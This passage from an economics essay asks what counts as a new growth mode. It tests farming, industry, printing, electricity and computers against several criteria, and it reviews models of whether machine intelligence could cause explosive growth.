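If the price elasticity of demand is one, the price falls as fast as the volume rises. The sector can then sell 40 per cent more every year without earning more, and its share of the economy halves about every 23 years as the rest of the economy grows. If the elasticity is below one, the share shrinks faster. The share keeps rising only if the elasticity is above one, and if demand stays that responsive, the growth of the whole economy approaches the sector's rate. Nordhaus therefore says that rapid progress in computing has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth".

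He examined American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods and services, such as telephones, computers and internet access, as a group gained share in every period he examined, even though their prices fell.

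The figures below, from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), show what this was worth in American nonfarm businesses during the computer boom.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from making computers, software and telecom equipment | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Points added each year by rising productivity in making them | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
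| Points added each year by investment in using them | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Total growth in labour productivity per year | 1.36% | 1.54% | 2.43% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that the sector's productivity grew by about 20 per cent a year at first and about 30 per cent at the end. The third row matters because a cheap product can help the rest of the economy even if the sector that makes it stays small. By the late 1990s, the two effects accounted for nearly three-quarters of all growth in labour productivity. Yet that growth was only about one percentage point higher than in the 1970s and 1980s, and Gordon dates the end of the revival to 2004. If the sector's share of output had kept rising at the pace of those years, it would have reached one half around 2100.

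This fits Hanson's observation that fast processes almost always slow to the pace of the economy around them. Exceptions are rare because an invention that improves only one kind of capital attracts money until its returns are no better than those elsewhere. In a separate paper in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, Hanson (1998) concludes that a technology can switch the economy to a fast mode only if it greatly raises the return on even the worst investment, so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital.

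### Technologies with many uses

General-purpose technologies come closest to meeting this condition. Economists use the term for technologies that start with much room for improvement, come into wide use for many purposes, and make other inventions more valuable. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts them with better bread ovens, which help only bakers.

Steam, the standard example, took a long time to have much effect on growth. Crafts estimates that stationary engines, excluding railways and steamships, added only 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. The figure reached 0.14 points only after 1870. In 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his engine, steam supplied no more power than water did, and engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock. Even in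 1870, mines and cotton mills used nearly half of all steam power.

Steam engines also improved through a chain of paradigms. Engines before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's burned 12.5, high-pressure engines in the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2, which made them 15 times as efficient as the engines before Watt. Yet the steam engine added almost nothing to growth for two generations, although many people regard it as the start of the industrial era.

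The benefits of general-purpose technologies come late and eventually run out, so these technologies should produce waves of growth. Growth may slow if the next technology isn't ready when the last is exhausted, and some economists think this happened in Britain between steam and electricity. A well-timed series of technologies could instead keep growth steady, as may have happened in the United States.

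### Competing counts of industrial revolutions

Gordon counts three industrial revolutions and considers the second the most important for productivity. Its main inventions, including running water, all appeared between 1870 and 1900. In 1885, the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Taps could end that work only once, so Gordon regards much of the growth from this revolution as unrepeatable. Spin-offs such as air conditioning and motorways kept American productivity growing quickly until 1972, whereas computers revived that fast growth for only eight years.

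Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, adds a fourth revolution, which began around 2010 with artificial intelligence and cloud computing. The management scholars Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee put the main break between electricity and the computer, as *Industry 4.0?* does.

Carlota Perez, who studies the history of technological change, counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. She defines a technological revolution in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) as a cluster of related technologies that transforms the whole economy. The cluster usually includes a cheap, widely used input, such as oil, and a new infrastructure. Each revolution starts with decades of turmoil, in which investors back experiments and old industries collapse. Governments then have to build new institutions before most people benefit.

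Perez argues that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution". In the 1930s, plastics and other synthetic materials entered nearly every industry, but they belonged to the existing system of oil, cars and mass production. She likewise regards artificial intelligence as a late part of the revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s.

Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, gives the most useful way to relate these counts to growth modes. His *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) distinguishes three levels of innovation. The lowest level is ordinary inventions, such as a new machine tool. The next is general-purpose technologies, such as electric power. The highest is changes in the basic mode of production, and he counts only three such modes: the stone age, the agricultural age and the industrial age.

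| Scheme | Divisions since about 1750 | Place of computers | Place of artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | three, from 1750, 1870 and 1960 | third revolution | not treated separately |
| Schwab | the same three and a fourth from about 2010 | third revolution | fourth revolution |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee; *Industry 4.0?* | two, industrial and digital | digital revolution | digital revolution |
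| Perez | five, from the 1770s, 1830s, 1870s, 1910s and 1970s | fifth revolution | fifth revolution |
| Crawford | one, the industrial age | industrial age | possible start of the next age |

Most of this disagreement is irrelevant to growth modes, because only Crawford ties his divisions to the growth of world product. Perez's five revolutions could all have happened inside a single industrial mode. Even Hanson's four-term fit, which includes an unexplained extra mode, has only two steps in the same 250 years.

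### Can a mode be a paradigm that took over?

Crawford needs a rule for deciding which innovations belong on the top level. Steam power, for example, is hard to place. Crafts treats it as a general-purpose technology, which would put it on the middle level with electricity, but Crawford names engines as the technology behind the whole industrial age. He says a new mode must be as fundamental to production as tools, farming or engines, but people can disagree about what is fundamental. His more useful suggestion is that a new mode changes which inputs limit production. Land limited farming economies, labour and capital drive industrial ones, and capital alone might drive the next. However, this is the same as the feedback criterion, which can be applied without the three levels.

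One could instead define a mode as a paradigm that came to govern the whole economy. If "govern" means having the largest share of output, a paradigm's own productivity gains can disqualify it. Farming shrank to a small part of rich economies partly because farmers became so productive. Manufacturing is now much smaller than services in those same economies, though nobody concludes that industrial growth is over. If "govern" means being in use everywhere, electricity qualifies, even though American income per person grew at about the same rate before and after it spread.

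Hanson's account suggests a better meaning, that the whole economy speeds up until it grows as fast as the paradigm did when small. Computing has not had this effect so far. Its performance per dollar doubled every year or two for decades, while world product took 15 to 19 years to double.

Steam comes surprisingly close to passing the test. Crafts's figures imply that British steam power doubled about every 14 years between 1760 and 1800, and at nearly the same average pace until 1907, while British output never doubled in less than about 29 years. Steam power, like scientific journals, was already growing at roughly the rate that world product reached in the twentieth century. This is weak evidence because the result depends on the series one picks. For example, horsepower from steam, water and wind together doubled only every 21 years.

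Calling steam the paradigm that took over also has a more basic problem. Electric motors and oil engines replaced most steam engines in factories and transport, and fast growth continued without them. The lasting change was the ability to keep finding successors. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, similarly identifies the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention". On this view, a mode is a chain of paradigms, and the definition has to specify where one chain ends and the next begins. Nesting can't settle that, since Kurzweil traces a single chain from the first cells to the computer.

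This test is better for ruling out candidates than for confirming them. If a fast-growing sector's share of spending stops rising while it is still small, or its growth slows to the pace of the economy, it has not started a new mode. Passing the test early on is only weak evidence that a sector has started one. In 2001, computing had been growing fast for decades and its share of American output was rising, but within a few years productivity growth had fallen back.

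## Farming, industry and the disputed cases tested against the criteria

Hanson devised growth modes to describe farming and industry, so any usable criterion has to include both. Farming is the harder case because archaeologists disagree about whether it made populations grow faster.

### Growth rates from radiocarbon

Radiocarbon dates let archaeologists estimate prehistoric growth without the guesswork in population atlases. Charcoal, bone and seeds contain radioactive carbon that decays at a known rate, so laboratories can date them. A larger population leaves more remains, so the number dated to each century gives a rough index of a region's population. Because each date is uncertain, researchers spread it over a range of years and add up the ranges. They also allow for the loss of older remains, which have had more time to rot or wash away.

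Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by 0.041 per cent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or adopting farming grew at about the same rate. Leaving out the correction for lost remains raises the foragers' rate only to 0.053 per cent.

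The population of these foragers grew about 130 times as fast as Hanson's foraging mode. If foragers everywhere grew this fast after the last ice age, farming can't have caused the speed-up. Zahid and colleagues suspect the cause was the global climate or something in human biology. Kelly went further in an interview with Wyoming Public Media (2016), suggesting that the only big change in human population growth came in the nineteenth century.

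If the world's population had also grown at 0.041 per cent a year, it would have risen from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 31 million by 5000 BCE, much closer to Blaxter's outlying estimate than to the usual 5 million. However, two American states aren't a representative sample of the world, particularly because people had settled the Americas fairly recently and had room to spread.

The study is also weaker evidence about later farming. Its growth estimate stops 6,000 years ago, about when farming begins to dominate in Hanson's curves. The population in Wyoming and Colorado then levelled off and declined, perhaps because people moved away. By the usual estimates, world population doubled about every 1,000 years between 5000 BCE and the year 1. Early farming populations may well have grown no faster than foraging ones, but later farming populations could still have done so. *Agentic processes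 in cultural evolution* similarly finds that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect before the middle of the present warm period, which began about 11,700 years ago.

### Populations that rise and crash

The foragers' slow, steady growth may also be partly an illusion. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) point out that most foragers in recent records grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, a hundred people would become a billion in about 1,600 years, so such growth can't have lasted. Tax records show that the numbers of Sámi foragers in northern Norway and Finland rose quickly and then crashed, in one case between 1645 and 1655, when officials also recorded a shortage of game.

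Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon would reveal such swings by simulating a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and drawing 5,000 dates from it. The curve showed only slow changes in the average. They conclude that the growth rates archaeologists measure reflect how many people the environment could feed, and that forager populations can't keep growing unless nature becomes more productive.

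If so, the populations of Wyoming and of European farmers could have grown equally fast for different reasons. A richer environment would have supported more foragers, while farmers could make the land yield more. But the simulation assumes that average population tracks the environment, so it can't rule out that better nets or food stores also helped foragers.

European evidence shows a more direct effect of farming. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among cemetery skeletons, which indicates how many children people had. Both measures show faster population growth after farming arrived. But according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, the population of most regions declined within a few hundred years of the first boom, although the overall trend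 was upward.

A model by Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, shows how a new source of food can produce a boom without lasting growth. In its simplest form,

dp/dt = rp − Sp²/K

where p is population, r is its fastest possible growth rate, K is the productivity of resources and S is the cost of living together in a society. Growth stops when p = rK/S. An innovation that doubles K therefore lets the population double once. To keep growing at the farming era's rate, people would have to double K every 900 years or so, through better crops, irrigation and other improvements.

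On this account, the start of farming had only a level effect, whereas a growth mode needed a continuing supply of innovations. Freeman and colleagues report that populations on nearly every continent had long spells of roughly exponential growth, whether they farmed or foraged, and that the surges linked to farming came in several waves. Between waves, populations sometimes shrank or fluctuated around the same size for centuries.

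The delay between farming and faster growth also varied widely. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds a considerable shift in population growth in Kyushu, southern Japan, about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming there. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (Fajardo, Riris and colleagues, 2026) finds that the growth rate of human activity in Colombia rose about 13-fold around 3,600 years ago, after people there had managed palms and tubers for some 8,000 years and made pottery for about 3,000.

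The earliest known goldwork and raised fields in Colombia date from around the time of the change. Fajardo and colleagues suggest that inventions began to build on one another once enough people were exchanging ideas. Growth may also partly explain the cluster, since a larger population leaves more goldwork for archaeologists to find. Either way, dating the farming mode from the first managed plants would put its start thousands of years too early in Colombia.

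### Less food for an hour's work

Farming doesn't seem to have spread because it was an easier way to get food. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, compared the calories foragers and farmers obtained per hour of work. He used mainly records of recent societies, choosing farmers with plenty of land and only hand tools. He counted the time spent processing grain, and allowed for grain kept as seed or lost in storage.

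Growing cereals returned about 1,040 kilocalories an hour, compared with about 1,660 for foraging. After further allowances for bad harvests and for the wait between sowing and eating, the farmers' return was slightly less than three-fifths of the foragers'. The sample of foragers is small and their returns vary widely, but most of the known biases favour the farmers. For example, modern cereals yield more than the first crops did, and recent foragers live on poor land because farmers took the better land.

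Bowles explains why people farmed anyway. A family could gain by planting a little if that replaced only its least rewarding foraging. Groups that settled down could raise children more easily, and farming fed more people on the same land. These groups also had stores worth defending, so they may have invested more in weapons and driven their neighbours out.

A rule that required a new mode to make workers more productive would therefore probably exclude farming, although world product could still rise because there were more people producing. Farming only strengthened the existing loop between people and ideas, but it also meets the strict feedback criterion because crops and herds were new inputs that people could accumulate. Farmers who set aside more grain for seed can reap more until they run out of land, whereas hunters who kill more deer this year find fewer next year.

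### English productivity before steam

Nobody doubts that industry sped up growth, but the start date depends on what one measures. The simplest model that Bouscasse and colleagues use to estimate English productivity is

W = cA / L^b

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, L is the number of workers and c is a constant. The exponent b describes how strongly a fixed amount of land holds wages down as the population grows.

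The Black Death of 1348 lets us measure b, because it killed workers for reasons unrelated to productivity. Wages and population before and after the plague give a b of 0.7, so halving the workforce would raise wages by about 62 per cent. If wages rise by more than the change in population can explain, productivity must have grown.

Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell until, by 1630, both were almost back to their 1300 levels, so productivity can have grown very little in between. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together. The fuller model, which adds capital, also puts the most likely start of growth at 1600. The simple version gives a 60 per cent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680.

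If the growth began in 1600, more than 150 years before James Watt's steam engine, steam can't have started it. But growth from 1600 to 1800 was too slow and brief to establish a new mode by itself. With land's exponent at 0.54, as in the fuller model, and wages held constant, productivity growth of 2 per cent a decade would have doubled the population about every 190 years. That is nearly five times as fast as the farming mode, but only about one doubling in the whole period.

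Earlier periods of growth had faded. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English population responded to higher wages so slowly that modest productivity growth could keep incomes high for centuries. They think this explains golden ages such as those in ancient Rome, Song China and the Netherlands. An observer in 1750 would have had little reason to expect England's growth to last.

The economy changed more fundamentally after 1760. Land's exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.29 over the next century, as coal and steam replaced energy that had come from fields and forests. Doubling both capital and labour would have raised output by 38 per cent before this change and by 64 per cent by 1860. This is good evidence for the looser feedback criterion, since an old loop from output to capital and labour had become much stronger. Dating industry from this change also puts its start some 160 years later than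 the productivity series does.

The gap between the dates may be partly an artefact of the model. Coal supplied 11 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and half of it in 1700, when steam engines were still negligible. Because the model holds the importance of land fixed until the 1760s, any land that coal saved before then appears as higher productivity. Some of the growth after 1600 may have been an early part of the same move away from dependence on land.

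Other assumptions affect the date less. If people also worked more days a year, as one series suggests, productivity growth still began in about 1600, at 3 per cent a decade before 1800 and 6 per cent afterwards. Estimates from other methods differ more. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's series, productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in British income per person from 1270 onwards.

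### Institutions, culture, wages and coal

The early start weakens Douglass North and Barry Weingast's famous explanation of industrial growth. They credited the Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which Parliament shared power with the Crown and property became more secure. Productivity had probably been growing for decades by then, and its growth did not speed up much immediately afterwards. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that growth began before these reforms, which may still have helped sustain it.

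Several other explanations fit a start around 1600 better. Henry VIII had confiscated and sold the monasteries' land, and small farmers had gained firmer rights to theirs. Atlantic trade was growing, and London's population rose from 55,000 in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Printing had made books much cheaper and more people could read, which may have encouraged the belief that science and reason could improve life. Robert Allen's explanation, which relies on high wages and cheap coal, fits the later acceleration better because England's high eighteenth-century wages were partly a result of earlier growth.

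Few of these causes are inventions, and each fits some criteria better than others. A culture of progress changes how people produce innovations, while printing changes how information travels. Coal makes production depend less on land, so machines and workers can add more to output. Secure property rights make it safer to invest and invent, but this strengthens existing feedback loops without creating a new one. Choosing a mechanistic criterion therefore means partly choosing an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. The criterion of a step in doubling time avoids this because it doesn't depend on what caused the step.

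Some researchers think industrial growth needed no new mechanism. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* proposes that the same feedback between population and technology drove growth among foragers, farmers and industrial societies, and that fossil fuels only gave it a rich new source of energy. If this is right, industry fails the strict feedback criterion but meets the looser one.

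### The disputed cases

The table adds six cases that people often propose as turning points.

| Case | Step in doubling time | New loop | Faster production or spread of innovations | New information transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | yes, but date and cause disputed | yes | probably | no |
| Industry | yes | looser version only | yes | partly |
| Language | unknown | possibly | yes | yes |
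| Cities and writing | no separate step | no | probably | yes |
| Printing | no | no | yes, mainly spread | yes |
| Scientific revolution | no separate step | not at first | yes | partly |
| Electricity | not at the frontier | no | yes, mainly spread | yes |
| Computers | not so far | strict version only | yes, mainly spread | yes |

Farming gets a "probably" in the third column because, in Kremer's figures, growth relative to population rose at least sevenfold after 5000 BCE. That suggests people improved their methods faster, though nobody has observed how. Farmers still taught their children by talking and showing. Industry gets a "partly" in the last column because specialists formed new networks but communicated mostly through print, an old medium.

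Language almost certainly helped innovations spread. It may even have created the loop between people and ideas, since a larger group gains little from its inventors if they can't explain what they've found. But the date language began is too uncertain, and the population figures are too sparse, to show a step change in growth.

Writing appeared around 3300 BCE, some 1,500 years after farming began to dominate in Hanson's fits, so it can't have started that acceleration. The first large cities arose in the same millennium as writing. They brought craftsmen and traders together, which should have helped new methods spread, but they still depended on food from the land around them. There could be a step here if growth is measured by De Long's index of technology instead of world product, since the index's growth rate rose about sixfold in the Bronze Age.

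Printing presses spread across Europe after 1450, but productivity in the English series stayed flat for another 150 years. One study that Bouscasse and colleagues cite found that cities with early presses grew substantially faster than similar cities without them. However, a city can grow because people move in from elsewhere, which adds nothing to the total population. Printing may have been necessary for later growth, but the 150-year delay makes it a poor marker for the start of a mode.

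The scientific revolution, from about 1550 to 1700, overlaps with the start of English growth, but that growth most likely began decades before Isaac Newton's main work and the first scientific journals. Koschnick's analysis of book titles also suggests that borrowing from theory did not make practical work more innovative until about 1740. Science and industry therefore seem to have started raising each other's output only after the scientific revolution was over. Its new methods of inquiry and open publication belong to the early history of the industrial mode, and no separate step in growth accompanied them.

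Electricity is harder to classify. Hanson's four-term fit has a fourfold speed-up in 1903, when electrification was under way. But American income per person grew at about the same rate before and after, and world growth can rise because more countries industrialise. Electric motors were a better kind of capital, but factories could already accumulate capital. The telegraph and telephone did change how information travelled, since messages no longer had to go by ship or train.

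Computers do best on the mechanistic criteria. They gave people a new way to copy and supply instructions, and they spread much faster than earlier technologies. But human skill has still contributed more than software to American growth, and growth in world product has not sped up. So computers pass the strict feedback criterion and fail the looser one.

### Which rules give three modes

Farming and industry meet both the criterion of a step in doubling time and the looser feedback criterion, and none of the six disputed cases clearly meets either. The strict feedback criterion gives an odd list that includes farming and computers but not industry, unless one dates industry from the later loop between schooling and technical progress. The criterion of new information transmission nearly reverses the usual list, because it excludes farming and includes language, writing, printing, electricity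 and computers.

If a new growth mode only has to produce or spread innovations faster, nearly every candidate qualifies. The criterion is more selective if the frontier itself must speed up and keep moving faster for several doublings. Probably only farming and industry meet that stricter version, but applying it would then require looking at growth.

So two criteria can give exactly the usual three modes, but only with further assumptions or judgements. The step criterion gives three with Hanson's CES curve and four with his sum of exponentials. If the Wyoming growth rate applied to the whole world, the first step would move back to the end of the ice age and would no longer correspond to farming. The looser feedback criterion excludes the unexplained mode of 1730 because nobody has identified a feedback loop for it, but applying the criterion requires judging which link set the growth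 rate at the time.

Neither rule explains why foraging counts as a mode. There was no earlier human economy to compare its growth with, and animal brains can't be measured in the same units as world product. Foraging is on the list because it came before the first step.

Other rules would fit just as well. One is that a new mode begins when most people change how they make a living. Foragers became farmers, and farmers' descendants moved into factories, shops and offices, so this rule also gives three modes. It excludes writing and printing, since most people went on farming after both. With only two transitions to match, it is easy to find a rule that fits, and the historical record can't show which rule would identify a third transition.

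## What machine intelligence would have to do to count as a mode

Most arguments that machine intelligence could start a new growth mode depend on a single change, which is that labour would become an input that an economy can accumulate. At present an economy can save part of its output to build more machines, but not more workers. If machines could do everything that workers do, a shortage of people would no longer hold growth back. Whether this would count as a new mode depends on how completely and cheaply machines replace people, and on the criterion used.

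### Workers that factories can make

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that even radical nanotechnology could not start a new mode. It would make capital for manufacturing far cheaper, but manufacturing makes up less than a tenth of the American economy, so the total would change only a little. Innovation that affected labour could have a much larger effect, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Hanson calls human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy.

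Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without setting off explosive growth. To explain how this could change, Hanson pictures all tasks as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on the high ground and machines as a rising sea. So far the sea has risen slowly, and each task it covered made many of the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised the pay of car designers. But if the land ahead is a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood a huge number of tasks at once.

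Hanson expects a plateau because he thinks the first machines of this kind will be computer copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most things. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. If the machines were instead far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, there would be a slope rather than a plateau, and growth would speed up more gradually.

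Hanson expects faster growth once machines can do most mental work, for three reasons that don't require the machines to be cleverer than people. Building a machine takes much less time than raising and educating a worker, and he thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of an additional worker would start to fall just as fast. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so they should improve even faster.

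The first reason would barely reach a threefold threshold for a new mode. The other two are more powerful but depend on how much of a machine worker is computer. A robot also needs motors, metal and electricity, which have not become cheaper nearly as fast as chips.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises a model that Hanson published in 2001. In the model, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence, and afterwards at roughly the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40 per cent a year. The economy would then double about every two years, a ninefold speed-up. This is far less than the 60-fold to 250-fold speed-up that Hanson gets by extrapolating from farming and industry, so his forecast of doublings within weeks or months relies mostly on the historical pattern.

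### Increasing returns that existed before

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world product exceeds its previous record by 30 per cent. Measuring growth against the record excludes recoveries from disasters.

Their first argument combines machine workers with research. If machines can do all the work, output is

Y = A K^β

where A is technology and K is all capital, including machine workers. Suppose investment in both capital and research doubles. Capital doubles, which adds β doublings to output. Technology eventually rises by another r doublings, where r = λ/(1 − φ) in Jones's equation for ideas. Growth keeps accelerating if each doubling of investment produces more than one doubling of output:

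β + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, based on American data on how much harder ideas have become to find. While people supply the labour, capital's exponent, β, is only about one third, so r + β is about 0.65 and the loop fades out. If machines supply the labour and doubling the machines doubles output, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Even if land and other fixed inputs reduced β to 0.7, the sum would still be just above 1.

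This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts the underlying theory that growth ultimately depends on the number of workers and researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that people who consider institutions more fundamental should be less confident that adding machine workers would have this effect.

On this account, machine intelligence would restore the increasing returns that the economy had when more output still led to more people. A strict rule that a new mode must have an unprecedented feedback loop might therefore exclude machine intelligence, even if it caused explosive growth.

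Treating machine labour as a different input from human labour avoids this problem. But the new loop would then have begun with the computer, or even the Jacquard loom, and machine intelligence would only strengthen it. The looser version of the feedback criterion avoids both problems because it requires only that the loop has become strong enough to set the growth rate.

The second argument needs no improvement in technology at all. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if

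c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building a machine that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that people save. They estimate c from an estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the price of chips. This gives about $15,000, and at that cost a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough.

The estimate assumes that software could use chips as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons. Without wear and tear, growth in the model is proportional to c^(−0.7), where c is the cost of a machine worker. If machine workers cost ten times as much, growth would fall from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent, only twice the present rate of world growth.

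Their third argument is that automating a large share of tasks within a few years would greatly raise output while the automation was under way. They accept that the surge might be temporary, in which case it would be a level effect. It could start a new mode only if the faster growth continued after the last of those tasks was automated.

### One formula and very different doubling times

Growiec's model in *Industry 4.0?* shows most clearly how much depends on the productivity of the machines. Each year an economy adds the output it saves to its capital and loses the capital that wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate

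g = s(Y/K) − δ

where s is the saving rate, Y/K is the output from each unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

In an ordinary economy, output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls as machines multiply, because there are too few people to work with them. Without better technology or more people, growth eventually stops. If machines can do every essential task, the extra machines need no people, so Y/K stays constant in the long run and output grows at a steady rate indefinitely.

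The table shows the result for a saving rate of 25 per cent and wear and tear of 5 per cent a year.

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3.3 per cent | 21 years |
| $0.60 | 10 per cent | 7 years |
| $1.00 | 20 per cent | 3.5 years |
| $1.40 | 30 per cent | 2.3 years |
| $11.00 | 270 per cent | 3 months |

The ratio in the first row is close to that of rich economies today. At that ratio, machines could replace every worker and world product would still double slightly more slowly than it did between 2000 and 2019, so the change would not meet the criterion of a step in doubling time. It would meet the looser feedback criterion, because capital accumulation would set the growth rate without any help from people. It would also count as a new mode under a rule based on how people make a living, because most people would stop earning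 theirs from work.

With a ratio of one, the same mechanism speeds up growth nearly sixfold. Erdil and Besiroglu's cheap machine workers imply a ratio of about 1.5, since 20 per cent of 1.5 is 30 per cent. To match the speed-up that came with industry, machines would have to produce output worth as much as they are about every month.

Growth in Growiec's model also settles at a steady rate, as a mode requires. Better software can't raise growth forever, because every physical action needs energy and the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficiently machines can use it. Software therefore becomes abundant, and the supply of machines determines how fast the economy grows. In Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument, by contrast, growth never settles. The criterion of a step in doubling time requires the new rate to last, so an economy that kept accelerating would meet only half of it. In practice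 something, perhaps energy or land, would eventually stop the acceleration and determine the new doubling time.

The result depends on machines doing every essential task. If some mental task always needs a person, Growiec finds no acceleration in any of his four remaining scenarios. Growth continues at a steady rate if past discoveries make research easier or have no effect on it. If they make research harder, growth slows, and it stops if knowledge also decays.

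### Research that speeds itself up

To meet the criterion about producing innovations, machine intelligence would have to speed up progress at the frontier and sustain the faster pace for several doublings. In Jones's American figures, technology grows in the long run about a third as fast as research effort, so for technology to improve by 10 per cent a year, research effort would have to grow by 30 per cent a year. Universities can't train people that fast, but manufacturers might be able to supply enough chips to run that many additional machine researchers.

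Research could also speed itself up without more chips. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, each improvement would let the same chips run more or better researchers. Software progress would accelerate if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, were greater than 1. For the economy as a whole, r is about a third, so research on fixed hardware would gradually slow down. In a literature review, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

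*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes. In its model, progress in one field of research also makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified case shows why it matters to combine the loops. Suppose that each doubling of research effort produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. The software loop fades out by itself. But if each doubling of software efficiency also earns enough money to buy 0.3 doublings of chips, research effort rises by 1.3 doublings, which produces

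0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

doublings of software efficiency. The result is above one, so progress accelerates, although neither loop could have sustained it alone.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of research tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the simulation is better evidence that growth could accelerate sharply than that it would reach any particular rate.

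The size of the research effect depends heavily on what a model includes. Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, also led *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. Even in the paper's most extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030. Physical tasks still hold research back in the model. The model also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues regard their figure as a likely lower bound.

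Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* assesses the loops separately. It puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50 per cent, and gives about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These estimates are about AI progress, however, and a technology can improve very fast for decades without changing the growth of world product, as computing did.

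### Copying skills

Machine intelligence already meets the criterion about transmitting information, because people can copy a trained model's skills as a file, including skills that nobody could have written out. Hanson expected the owners of machine workers to train a few intensively and then make many copies of the best.

Copying machine intelligence would affect growth mainly by spreading existing skills faster, so it would raise the growth rate permanently only if the copies also advanced the technological frontier. Copying could start a new growth mode by multiplying the number of workers and researchers, but the criteria based on feedback and research already cover that case.

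### Tasks that stay human

The main argument against a new mode is that a few remaining human tasks could hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. Making a phone requires design, chips, assembly, transport and repair, and a superb design is worth little if the factory can't assemble it. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share x of the economy, and everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by

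(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives the resulting increase for two values of σ.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 per cent of the economy | 0.9 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 19 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 95 per cent of the economy | 3.6-fold | 20-fold |

Even the last row describes a one-off gain. With σ at 0.3, output doubles less than twice, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 per cent of tasks. With σ at 0.5, output doubles more than four times, more than in the shortest mode in Hanson's tables. A modest change in σ, which is poorly measured, can therefore determine whether the boom lasts long enough to look like a mode. Charles Jones has used both values, 0.3 in work with Tonetti and 0.5 in work with Korinek.

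The formula also leaves out the other jobs displaced workers could take. If machines took over all office work, many office workers could move into nursing or construction, which would strengthen the weak links. So the figures in the table are too low for an economy in which people can change jobs.

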